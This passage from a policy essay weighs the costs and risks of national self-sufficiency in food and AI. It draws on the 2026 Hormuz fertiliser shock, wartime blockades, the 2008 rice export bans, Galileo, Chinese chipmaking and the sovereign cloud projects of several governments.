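| Frontier programme, long cut-off | €2 billion | 0.6 | €20 billion | One in 6 years |

Whether self-sufficiency in wheat pays depends on the cost of growing it. Planners know roughly how much people eat and what a shortage would do, but the extra cost of home-grown wheat can be more than ten times as high in one country as in another. The €800 in the table is close to what Saudi Arabia paid above the world price in the early 1980s.

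For AI, the result depends mostly on the loss, which is 40 times as large in one case as in the other. Nobody has measured the loss well in either case. Two officials can therefore agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions if one is thinking of a long wartime cut-off and the other of June 2026.

The last row of the table also makes the frontier programme look better than it is, because it compares the programme with no protection. A country that already has the fallback would pay another €1.95 billion a year to avert another 20% of the loss. Against a long cut-off, the extra spending is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1,950 / (0.2 × 20,000), or about 49%, roughly one cut-off every two years. The same test applies in food, where a grain reserve may already avert much of the loss at lower cost.

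A chip factory costs money for years before it makes anything, and *f* is zero until then. If a country pays for 20 years and is protected for only the last 15, the threshold rises by a third. The cost of a frontier programme also grows. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the €2 billion would become €11.5 billion after two years, and the programme would then pay only if long cut-offs came almost every year.

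The formula compares averages, so a government can reasonably pay more than the formula allows to avoid a rare disaster, such as a famine or the loss of air defences.

### When farmers and firms keep too little capacity

Private companies might be expected to provide the insurance of home production without help, because a company that can still make a product when imports run short can sell it at a very high price. *Precautionary protectionism* (Traiberman and Rotemberg, 2023) examines when a government should step in.

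Their model starts from comparative advantage and adds that a country that doesn't make something today will find it more expensive to make tomorrow, which an earlier version calls "rustiness." In the published version, a country can't start making new goods once a crisis has begun. The crisis is a sudden rise in demand for goods made abroad, like the worldwide rush for masks in 2020. Because production has to be in place beforehand, the best policy uses tariffs in normal times to keep more industries going at home.

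Traiberman and Rotemberg find that the government should support industries that are nearly competitive and never protect those in which the country is far behind, even if a crisis hits exactly those goods.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a part costs €100 to import in nine years out of ten and €300 in the tenth. The average price is (9 × 100 + 300) / 10 = €120, so a country gains by making the part at home if it can do so for less than €120. If making it at home costs €400, the country should import it even in the crisis year. This conclusion holds only if imports are available at some price. If they were cut off completely, a country that could not manage without the part might sensibly make it for €400.

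In this example, a company that can make the part for €110 needs no help. It loses €10 in each normal year and gains €190 in the crisis year, for an average profit of €10 a year. But governments rarely let companies charge three times the usual price in an emergency. If the company expects a price cap of €150, it gains only €40 in the crisis year and loses €5 a year on average, so it closes. Price controls, or even the expectation of them, can therefore leave a country with less capacity than it needs. Some companies also can't borrow enough to survive nine bad years. The American mask maker Prestige Ameritech hired about 150 workers during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, then had to lay them off when hospitals went back to cheaper imports.

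*Choosing between Protectionism and Free Trade in an Uncertain World* (Debaere, Glaser and Willmann, 2016) gives another reason for protection. In its model, companies decide where to invest before they know how trade will go. They care only about average profit, while consumers also dislike risk, so companies specialise in exports more than consumers would like. But the model doesn't always favour protection. When both countries face uncertainty, trade insures against trouble at home and protection insures against trouble abroad, so a government can get more of one kind of insurance only by accepting less of the other.

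Both models support keeping existing capacity more strongly than building it from nothing. Europe still makes chips for cars and factories, and if those plants closed, their engineers would move on and reopening would take years. That is a reason to help the plants through a bad period, but it gives a country with no chip industry little reason to build an advanced factory. A more obvious choice for such a country is to keep enough engineers employed to run and repair AI systems, because it could not train them during a cut-off.

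In the earlier version of their paper, Traiberman and Rotemberg find that the best amount of protection can rise or fall when the feared shock becomes larger or less predictable. So a minister who says the danger has grown still has to show that a particular industry is worth protecting.

A government can also pay for spare capacity without tariffs. In the example with the price cap, a yearly payment of just over €5 for each part that the company stands ready to make would keep the company open, and the country as a whole would gain €10 a year on average. A government could do the same for computing by paying data centres to give hospitals and emergency services priority in a cut-off.

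## Whether home production ends dependence

Home production protects a country only if that production can continue when foreign supplies stop. Farms need fertiliser, fuel and seed, and data centres need chips, electricity and software. A country that imports these still depends on foreign suppliers, even if it grows all its own grain or runs all its own computing. Critics of self-sufficiency therefore argue that it only moves dependence from the finished product to the inputs. A war in 2026 tested this argument in the case of food.

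### Fertiliser and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. By mid-March, exports through the strait had fallen to less than 5% of their earlier volume, according to the FAO's chief economist, Torero Cullen, in *The Clock Is Ticking*.

The Gulf has plenty of cheap natural gas, which factories use to make urea and other nitrogen fertilisers. Up to 30% of the world's fertiliser trade passed through the strait in 2024, according to *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026). *Chokepoint*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates a higher share for urea, at 35% of world exports. By April the world price of urea had roughly doubled.

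Countries that grow their own grain were still exposed to the rise in fertiliser prices. The United States is the world's largest maize exporter, but it imports much of its nitrogen fertiliser, and Qatar is one of its two main suppliers of urea. According to figures quoted by CSIS, a ton of urea cost an American farmer the equivalent of 75 bushels of maize in December 2025 and 126 bushels in early March.

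India's dependence on imports had shifted from grain to urea, and then to gas. India grows nearly all its own rice and wheat and makes most of its own urea, but its urea factories run largely on imported gas. Some cut production within two weeks of the attack because gas had become so expensive.

Phosphate fertiliser has a similar hidden input, sulphur, and the war disrupted about 45% of the world's sulphur trade. The American company Mosaic cut phosphate production in Florida and Louisiana for lack of sulphur, and Russia extended a ban on sulphur exports to protect its own factories, according to S&P Global's *Sulfur scramble* (2026).

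The Gulf states had a more urgent problem. They import most of their grain and vegetable oil, much of it through the strait, and had to find new routes for food within weeks, while American and Indian farmers had until the next planting to find fertiliser.

### How other exporters' limits added to the shock

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 21 million tonnes a year of urea export capacity, and governments outside the Gulf could make the fertiliser shortage better or worse. China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia supplied 47% of non-Gulf nitrogen and phosphate exports in 2020–21, and all four have since restricted their sales. *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, published on the Food Security Portal by researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and North Dakota State University, models what would happen if these countries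 changed their limits.

| What the four exporters do | Change in urea exports | Effect on the urea price |
|---|---|---|
| Relax their existing limits | 6.1 million tonnes more | Below the pre-war price by early 2027 |
| Tighten them slightly | 1 million tonnes less | $29 a tonne higher |
| Tighten them severely | 3.5 million tonnes less | $134 a tonne higher |

Each million tonnes lost adds $29 to the price in the mild case and an average of $38 in the severe one. Prices react this strongly because producers can't quickly make more. Plants already run at 85–95% of capacity when prices are high, and a new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. India, which buys almost a fifth of the world's urea imports, also fixes the price its farmers pay, so they have little reason to use less. Farmers in Brazil and Southeast Asia therefore have to cut back more.

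Events have already differed from these projections. The model assumed that half of normal trade through the strait would return by August. The two sides agreed in June to reopen it, according to Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues (2026), in *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*. But Middle East fertiliser exports were still down by 70% at the end of October, according to Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*.

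Even so, nitrogen prices fell sooner than the model had projected. The fertiliser research centre IFDC (2026) reports that the main Middle East urea price was $450 a tonne at the end of July, half its April peak, and links the fall to China's decision to allow some exports. By September nitrogen prices were close to pre-war levels, though phosphate was still expensive, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026). The model had assumed that China would keep urea exports as restricted as in 2024, when it exported only 0.26 million tonnes. China exported 5.8 million tonnes in 2025, so the assumption may have been too pessimistic.

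Farmers also bought less nitrogen fertiliser, and may have cut their use by around 5%, according to data from the broker StoneX in UkrAgroConsult's *Global nitrogen fertilizer prices fall 1.5 times amid weak demand*. This helped lower the price but may also reduce future harvests.

So far the effect on world food has been small. In its December update, the FAO (2026) put the 2026 cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% less than the year before, and food prices in November were 5.4% higher than a year earlier. In its November outlook, the FAO (2026) forecast a 1.8% rise in cereal stocks, mainly because Russia and Ukraine are struggling to export their wheat.

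The 2027 harvests are at greater risk because high fertiliser and fuel costs are discouraging farmers from planting. South Africa may plant about 10% less maize, partly because of the weather. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), UN official Jorge Moreira da Silva warns that 45 million people could face severe food insecurity if farmers keep missing planting seasons. He says farmers in Nepal can no longer afford fertiliser and food prices in Sudan doubled in six months, though Sudan is also in a civil war.

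For most grain growers, then, home production turned a sudden food shortage into a slower and more expensive problem with inputs. That is a benefit, but a smaller one for farmers who can't afford the higher input prices.

### Why Britain withstood blockade

Britain's experience in the two world wars suggests that dependence on imports can matter less than how well a country adapts. Before 1914 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat and more than half its calories. Germany produced about four-fifths of its own food, yet Germans went much hungrier than Britons during the First World War. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the American economist Mancur Olson tried to explain Britain's success.

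Olson's main answer was substitution. He thought it was a mistake to divide goods into essentials and luxuries, because nearly every good has some uses that people can give up. A country that needs bread can still do without white bread and stop feeding grain to pigs. When imports fall, it can drop the least important uses first and find other ways to meet the rest, so it loses much less than the size of the missing imports suggests.

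In the Second World War, for example, British millers raised the share of each grain of wheat that went into flour from about 73% to 85%, which gave about 16% more flour from the same wheat. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops, because land used for wheat or potatoes feeds many more people than the same land used for cattle. Wheat and potato harvests roughly doubled between the late 1930s and 1943, while the weight of imported food and animal feed fell by about half.

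Britain could convert grassland to crops in wartime partly because it had relied on imports in peacetime. Cheap foreign grain had led farmers to leave fertile land as grass. A country that already ploughs all its good land to meet a self-sufficiency target has no such reserve.

Germany's high self-sufficiency in food also hid a dependence on imported fertilizer. Its farmers had used large amounts of nitrate from Chile until the British blockade stopped the supply, and much of the synthetic nitrogen made in German factories went into explosives.

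The strongest objection to using Britain as an example is that its imports never stopped. The Royal Navy kept the Atlantic open, though German submarines came close to closing it in the spring of 1917, and the United States and Canada kept sending food. Britain therefore showed that a country can manage with half its usual food imports, but not that it can manage with none. Some of the home production that replaced imported food also depended on imports, including American tractors and North African phosphate.

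Britain also had a rich economy and a government that could ration food effectively. Bengal, then under British rule, had neither in 1943. It normally imported only a small part of its rice, but Japan's conquest of Burma cut off those imports, and wartime inflation and official failures made food unaffordable for the poor. An estimated 2 to 3 million people died.

Substitution works better when using AI than when making it. A government can move chips from advertising to hospitals, or replace the best model with a slightly weaker one. But an old chip factory can't switch to making the most advanced processors the way a pasture can switch to wheat.

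### The inputs of a data centre in Abu Dhabi

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Washington think tank CNAS updated in August 2026, includes the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. The emirate's government sponsors the project, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and keeps its data in Abu Dhabi. The project uses more than 4,000 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and cloud software from Oracle, both American companies.

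Nvidia needs American permission to export those chips. Making them also depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, memory mainly from South Korea, and ASML's lithography machines, which contain German mirrors and light sources from California. Even if Abu Dhabi owned every building and employed every operator, it would not control the export permission or the supply chain.

Before the war, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan also relied indirectly on gas from neighbouring Qatar. The factories use a great deal of electricity, and Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported gas. At the time, about a third of that gas came from Qatar by ship through the Strait of Hormuz, and the law required importers to store only about 11 days' supply.

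The closure of the strait did disrupt gas supplies. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and 83% of that went to Asia in 2024. After a drone hit a Qatari gas facility on 3 March, European gas prices rose to more than 50% above their pre-war level, according to IFPRI's *The Iran war*. Higher gas prices raise electricity prices for data centres in many countries, including those that own all their chips.

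Chipmakers also use helium to cool silicon wafers. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply, extracting it from natural gas at Ras Laffan, the industrial city damaged by attacks in the war. Olson's argument fits helium well, because many of its uses, such as party balloons, are easy to give up. Chipmakers can outbid those users, since helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. When the 2017 blockade also forced Qatar to close its helium plants for some weeks, chip production continued.

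The war also hit data centres directly. Amazon reported in early March that drones had damaged its sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A government that moves its computing home is safer from foreign orders but more exposed to attacks on its own territory, so it may want to keep a backup copy abroad.

Electricity is another risk. The United Arab Emirates generates about a quarter of its power from nuclear energy and most of the rest from gas, some of which arrives by pipeline from Ras Laffan in Qatar. Qatar kept that pipeline open during the 2017 blockade against it, even though the Emirates took part.

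Dependence on foreign software is easier to overlook because software isn't physically shipped. Nvidia's chips need its drivers and programming tools, and Oracle's cloud needs regular security updates. Switching to AMD or Intel chips would mean rewriting a lot of code, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, and both companies are also American.

### Foreign partners in sovereign projects

Many governments rely on American companies for AI, as Abu Dhabi does. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries. Between the April and August versions of the index, the share of projects with a foreign partner fell from about 70% to 63%. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner still involve an American company, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

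The fall from 70% to 63% may not mean that countries have become less dependent, because the index counts only the partners that projects disclose. The South Korean model A.X K1 has only Korean partners listed, but its makers trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. A planned Spanish supercomputer for health research has only Spanish and European partners listed, but its sponsors haven't said whose chips it will use.

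Counting partners can also make a project look more dependent than it is. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Llama is American, but its weights are open, so relying on it carries little risk of a cut-off. About 40% of the model projects started from scratch, and most of those models are small. But the canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it beat a version of Llama at that task.

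Meinhardt and colleagues similarly find that the products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign give buyers more control over data and operations, but often change how buyers depend on these companies instead of ending that dependence. They describe three kinds of sovereign cloud. The last column of the table is a judgement based on who operates each kind.

| Kind of cloud | Who operates it | If the American company had to withdraw |
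|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud with extra controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The American company | The service could stop at once |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS and Bleu in France | A local company using Google's or Microsoft's technology | The service could continue for a time without updates |
| Disconnected cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud | Local staff with security clearance, on separate equipment | The service could continue longest, until it needed new parts or software |

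A customer of Microsoft's standard sovereign cloud can keep the encryption keys outside it, so Microsoft can't read the data. This doesn't keep the service running, so a buyer who is mainly worried about a cut-off gets more from the other two kinds of sovereign cloud. But Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about whether all the "disconnected" systems are truly separate.

Suppliers can also withdraw for commercial reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain, which was meant to provide domestic computing, without any government ordering it to.

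Owning equipment is also of little use without people who can run it. Yew and colleagues, who compare sovereign AI to oil, recommend measuring how much technology foreign companies actually pass on to their hosts. This mattered in Iran, where foreign technicians left after the country nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951. Britain and the major oil companies also kept buyers away, and exports almost stopped until 1954.

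### How quickly each loss would hurt

Supporters of home production can reply that some kinds of dependence are much safer than others. A country keeps its chips if their maker stops selling, but it can lose a remote service within a day, as happened in June 2026. Depending on equipment instead of remote services therefore gives a country time, even if it doesn't make the country independent.

How much that time is worth depends on how long the country would need to find a replacement:

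gap in supply = time needed to replace the input − time the country can manage without it

If the result is negative, there is no gap. Stocks lengthen the time a country can manage, and a second supplier shortens the time it needs. The table ranks inputs by how soon losing them would cause harm. The times are rough estimates that assume no special preparation.

| Input | When the loss would hurt | Time needed to replace it |
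|---|---|---|
| Remote AI model | Minutes to hours | Hours to weeks |
| Foreign-run cloud service | Minutes to hours | Months |
| Imported gas for power stations | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Imported grain | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Security updates for software | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Fertiliser | The next planting season | Months from another exporter, or 3 to 5 years from a new ammonia plant |
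| New AI chips | One to several years | Ten years or more from a new domestic industry |
| Lithography machines, for a country that makes chips | Several years, or sooner if servicing stops | Ten years or more |

The losses felt soonest are not always the worst. A hospital that loses access to a remote model is affected immediately, but it may be able to switch to another the same day. If a country that could no longer import chips could use its existing ones for five years but needed 15 to build an industry that could replace them, it would face a ten-year gap. A government that prepared only for the most immediate losses would neglect the loss of chip imports.

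Fertiliser is a special case because crops need it at particular times. If farmers have enough for two months but need four to find another seller, they go without for two months, and if that gap falls at planting time it can reduce the whole year's harvest. Governments hold emergency stocks of oil, but Torero Cullen points out that there are no coordinated world reserves of fertiliser. A country that spends heavily on growing its own wheat may get more protection from storing a few months' fertiliser than from planting more wheat.

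For AI, the table suggests starting with local operation of the cloud services that hospitals and emergency services rely on, because their loss would do immediate harm and take months to repair. Domestic chipmaking would protect against a longer disruption, but only a few countries could realistically achieve it.

The advantage of owning chips also depends on sellers having no way to switch them off. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no "kill switches". But a bill introduced in the US Congress that year would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location, to stop smuggling. If governments went further and required chips to get regular permission from the seller to keep running, a chip in a domestic data centre could stop working almost as quickly as a remote service.

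## When self-sufficiency calms rivals and when it provokes them

The argument that self-sufficiency contributes to an AI race rests mostly on models with invented numbers. History is a rougher but more concrete guide, because governments have already sought independence in rice, oil and satellite navigation. Rivals responded to some of these efforts with hoarding or war and hardly reacted to others.

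### How rice exporters closed their markets

World rice production rose in 2006–07 and stocks held steady. Yet the price of Thai rice, the usual benchmark, rose from $335 a tonne to more than $1,000 in the six months to April 2008. David Dawe and Tom Slayton blame governments for the price rise in a chapter of Prakash's *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (2011).

| Date | Decision |
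|---|---|
| 9 October 2007 | India bans exports of ordinary rice, then replaces the ban with a high minimum price |
| Mid-January 2008 | Egypt suspends exports for almost a month, then taxes them |
| 5 February | Vietnam stops new export sales |
| 11 March | The Philippines, the largest importer, pays $716 a tonne, almost 50% more than in its previous purchase |
| Late March | Cambodia bans exports, and Egypt restores its ban |
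| 1 April | India returns to a full ban |
| 17 April | The Philippines pays $1,200 a tonne |

India's first ban had more to do with wheat than with rice. A poor harvest in 2006 had forced India to import 6.7 million tonnes of wheat, the most in over 30 years. With elections coming and wheat prices rising, the government preferred to keep its rice in the country. The USDA Economic Research Service counts Vietnam among the first to act, because Vietnam had also stopped new sales in 2007. Dawe and Slayton regard that earlier halt as routine, since Vietnam usually fills its export quota by late summer.

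Importers made the shortage worse by trying to protect themselves. The Philippines bought heavily at above-market prices even though private traders there held plenty of rice and farmers were about to harvest a record dry-season crop. Malaysia announced that it would raise its national stock from two weeks' supply to three months'. A reserve helps in a crisis, but a government that starts building one during the crisis takes rice that others need.

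Thailand never closed its market, and it exported more than 11.7 million tonnes of rice in the year to September 2008. The panic ended in May 2008, soon after an unnamed American official said that Washington would not object if Japan sold some of its 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice. Prices began to fall within days. Japan never shipped the rice it later promised, so the prospect of extra supply seems to have been enough to bring prices down. The Philippines had also abandoned a large purchase that month, which probably helped.

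In *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, Martin and Anderson (2011) estimate that policies shielding domestic consumers caused about 45% of the increase in rice prices in 2006–08 and about 30% of the increase in wheat prices. These policies included importers' tariff cuts as well as exporters' bans. Martin and Anderson compare the result to a stadium where everyone stands up to see better and nobody sees any better. A bad harvest moves the world price twice as far if every government lets only half of the change reach its own consumers, and 6.7 times as far if each lets through only 15%.

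One export restriction can also lead to another. *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, by Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, models governments that step in when food costs more than their people are used to paying. Suppose a bad harvest elsewhere adds $100 a tonne to the world price, and two large exporters can each respond by taxing exports just enough to keep prices normal at home. Every $1 of tax by either exporter raises the world price by another 25 cents. If only one responds, it needs a tax of $133 a tonne, and the world price ends up $133 above normal. If both respond, each needs a tax of $200, and importers pay $200 a tonne more than normal, twice the original increase.

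To test the idea, Giordani and colleagues collected 281 trade measures from 77 countries for 2008–11. A government was more likely to act on a product when other governments' measures already covered more of the world's trade in it. A typical increase in others' measures raised the probability by 0.75% to 8.55%, depending on the statistical method, so the size of the effect is unclear. An earlier version of the paper, by Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, found that large exporters reacted most. The data start after India's first ban and show whether a government acted but not how strongly, so they can't show the chain of decisions in 2007–08.

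The rice crisis is good evidence that self-protection can spread, but more so for hoarding than for growing food. India already grew enough rice to feed itself when it banned exports, and a country that plants more rice leaves more for everyone else. For AI, the closest parallels to the 2007–08 policies are withholding models from foreigners and rushing to buy chips during a shortage. Open-weight models may have the same calming effect as Japan's rice, because a government that knows it has a fallback has less reason to panic.

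### Germany and Japan between the wars

Fear of a cut-off had far worse consequences in the 1930s. Hunger during the Allied blockade in the First World War had contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of German civilians, and German leaders were determined not to face another blockade. In November 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia.

In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the historian Nicholas Mulder, who wrote *The Economic Weapon* (2022), describes the German reaction. Within weeks, German defence planners were discussing how to withstand similar treatment. They wanted "raw materials freedom", meaning that no foreign power could stop them from fighting by cutting off their imports. The Four Year Plan of 1936 aimed to make Germany independent in fuel within 18 months and ready for a war of conquest within four years.

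Germany was already trying to grow more of its own food, and by the usual estimates it raised its food self-sufficiency from about 68% in the late 1920s to about 83% by 1939. But it still imported much of its fat and animal feed. Chemists could replace some imports, such as motor fuel, which they made from coal using enormous amounts of energy, but they couldn't make farmland. In the secret memorandum behind the Four Year Plan, Hitler wrote that the lasting solution was to take more territory. In 1941 German officials planned to feed their army from Soviet farms, knowing that tens of millions of people there would starve.

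Japan also sought security through its empire. After riots over rice prices in 1918, it expanded rice growing in its colonies of Korea and Taiwan and shipped much of the crop home. By 1941 its greatest weakness was oil, most of which came from the United States. That July the American government froze Japan's assets, and officials then turned the freeze into an oil embargo while President Roosevelt was away meeting Churchill. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined the embargo. According to Mulder, a trade treaty might have given Japan up to 60% of the Dutch colony's oil, enough for its basic needs, but Japan asked for too much and the talks failed. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and soon afterward it seized the colony's oil fields.

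The obvious objection is that both countries wanted conquest before anyone threatened their supplies. Hitler had called for land in the east in *Mein Kampf* ten years before the sanctions on Italy. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and the embargo was a response to its later advances in China and Indochina. The National Interest's *In War, the Economic Weapon Is No Silver Bullet* adds that Japanese officials had a plan for autarky, but that fighting with China in 1937 disrupted it.

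Mulder accepts much of this. He thinks war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable, and told the Hoover Institution that for such powers the threat of sanctions "merely accelerated the timetable for aggression". He thinks Japan's path was less fixed, because its leaders long disagreed about whom to fight. The economist Ludwig von Mises saw autarky as Germany's motive for war. Mises Wire, published by an institute that promotes free markets, quotes him as writing that "it aims at war because it wants autarky". Historians who stress Nazi racism doubt that. Hitler's memorandum suggests that the two aims reinforced each other, since he wanted self-sufficiency so that Germany could fight, and also wanted territory to make it self-sufficient.

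Fear of blockade did not make every country aggressive. Switzerland, surrounded by Germany, Italy and their allies from 1940, nearly doubled its cropland without threatening any other country. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* notes that the threat of sanctions restrained weaker states, such as Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s. Fear of blockade led to war when a state dependent on imports was strong enough to expand and already wanted to.

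Self-sufficiency in AI does not require more land the way self-sufficiency in food or oil did. China can build chip factories and train engineers within its own borders. Taiwan is the one place where control of territory and the supply of chips are closely connected.

### A second set of navigation satellites

Galileo, the European alternative to America's GPS, is a more encouraging case. The United States opposed it at first, and in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object. Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal, so American forces would have struggled to jam Galileo in a war zone without also jamming their own signal.

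The two sides settled the problem in 2004, when Europe changed its signals and both agreed to make their civilian services work together. Most phones now use both systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their phones kept using GPS.

By 2020 Europe had spent more than €10 billion on Galileo to duplicate GPS, which Europeans could already use for free but Washington could withhold. Even so, Galileo did not start a military race. A navigation system needs roughly 24 to 30 satellites to cover the globe, and a government gains little by launching hundreds more. In that respect Galileo is more like a reserve of computing for essential services than a frontier training programme.

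China agreed in 2003 to invest €200 million in Galileo, but Europe kept it out of the most sensitive parts. China then expanded its own system, BeiDou, which its armed forces use to guide missiles. It also claimed radio frequencies that Europe wanted for Galileo's encrypted government service. Europe calmed its American ally by negotiating over Galileo, but it may have encouraged China to build a rival system by excluding it from sensitive work.

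### What started China's chip drive

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the American export controls, so the dates don't support the strong form of the claim, often made by critics, that the controls created the industry they were meant to prevent. According to Chan, China founded its two largest chip manufacturers, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014 it set out to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030, and in 2015 it adopted a target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025. By one industry estimate, it was making only about a sixth of them in 2021.

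China's ambitions helped cause America's controls. The October 2022 controls covered chip-making equipment as well as chips, and American officials justified them partly by the military uses of advanced computing. The officials were trying to slow a Chinese effort that had begun years earlier.

Chan says that two waves of controls sharply accelerated that effort. The first, under President Trump's first administration, stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China. After the second, in 2022 and 2023, China went from concentrating mostly on chips themselves to trying to replace the whole supply chain. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

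State spending fits the view that American pressure sped up an existing programme. China's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, before any of these controls. It raised about 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and about 344 billion in a third in 2024. The industry and its costs were also growing, so the controls can't explain the whole increase.

The larger effect was probably on customers. Subsidies could pay for a factory, but Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better. Once the United States restricted those chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained buyers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Those buyers also helped the chipmakers fix their software.

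Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington opened the way for sales, which suggests that export controls were not the only cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. China either wanted its own chips anyway or no longer trusted the supplier.

The episode also shows how hard it is to judge whether controls make a race safer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose controls widen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, safety improves from 0.4 to 0.5, but if enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Supporters of the controls expect the first result, and critics expect something closer to the second.

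The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the critics' case that American officials talk as if the first country to build human-level AI will win everything, and that this has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chan lends this some support, since he thinks Chinese policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about reaching human-level AI first. But he favors limited controls on advanced chips, partly to keep American technology out of China's armed forces.

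### After the June order

The American order of June 2026 tested how allies react to a sudden loss of AI. European Union policy reveals little about that reaction, because the Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also argued for greater self-reliance before the order, in a speech at Davos that January. He said that a country that can't feed, fuel or defend itself has few options, but warned that a world of fortresses would be poorer and more fragile.

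The order was followed mostly by diplomacy and proposals. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Days later he hosted the G7 summit in Evian. *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Andrea Renda as saying that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Macron had spoken to Xi Jinping before the summit, and another analyst read this as an attempt to play China off against the United States.

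Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Nolan. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) goes further, saying Europe must build its own capacity for frontier research and should set aside part of its public computing for this.

Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used the order, which imposed a cut-off in the name of safety, to argue for less caution. He criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, a reaction close to what people who worry about a race fear. Sandra Wachter drew the opposite lesson and told Nolan that the language of racing serves the companies that build the technology.

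Some buyers may respond by changing suppliers instead of producing more themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that countries that turn away from American AI will choose Chinese systems. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks so too, because he doubts buyers will choose European ones. If they are right, American restrictions will do more to strengthen China than to create new AI powers.

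Most of this evidence is statements from the first few weeks, and politicians can demand a European model without paying for one. Later proposals to raise Europe's share of world computing to 15% were more ambitious, but they were still recommendations in late November. The order seems to have strengthened an existing movement but not yet started a new race.

### Training or running models

Whether that movement alarms rivals depends partly on what governments buy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an analyst who finds that most announced money goes towards training models, even though running them creates most of the economic value and nearly all the legal risk. That would be worrying if governments were going to build what they have announced.

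Investment totals are an unreliable guide to national AI plans because a few giant programmes dominate them. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment disclosed in an April 2026 index. The Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Saudi Arabia's state company, HUMAIN, plans to spend over $100 billion as it builds towards 2,200 megawatts of data centres. India concentrates on models in its own languages for schools and clinics, and Kenya wants to use its geothermal power to host computing for others.

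The same chips can do both training and inference, so a government can announce a training centre and use it for hospital work, or build an inference centre and later use it for training.

### Whether Taiwan's chips deter war

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and TSMC's factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Many people call the industry a "silicon shield" because an invasion would probably stop production, which gives Beijing a reason to hold back and Washington a reason to defend the island.

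It is hard to know whether the shield works. China and Taiwan avoided full-scale war through the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, long before TSMC opened in 1987, so chips can't explain all of the peace. China's direct reliance on TSMC has also fallen. Customers in China provided about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024, after the United States restricted what the company could make for them. But Chinese factories still assemble phones and computers that contain Taiwanese chips, so their losses in a war would be far larger than those revenue shares indicate.

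An article in the Cairo Review argues that Taiwan's chips could make war more likely. If Beijing believed that those chips had brought American companies close to human-level AI, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. The article offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but its reasoning can hold in some circumstances and the silicon shield argument, that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, in others.

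A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips would cost China *c* and the United States *u*, and that Beijing values each unit of American loss at *w*. The chips discourage an attack if *c* is greater than *w* × *u*, or in other words if

*w* < *c* / *u*

The costs in the table are invented.

| Who relies on Taiwan's chips | *c* | *u* | Chips discourage an attack if *w* is below |
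|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, heavily | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| The United States heavily, China little | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| China heavily, the United States less | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
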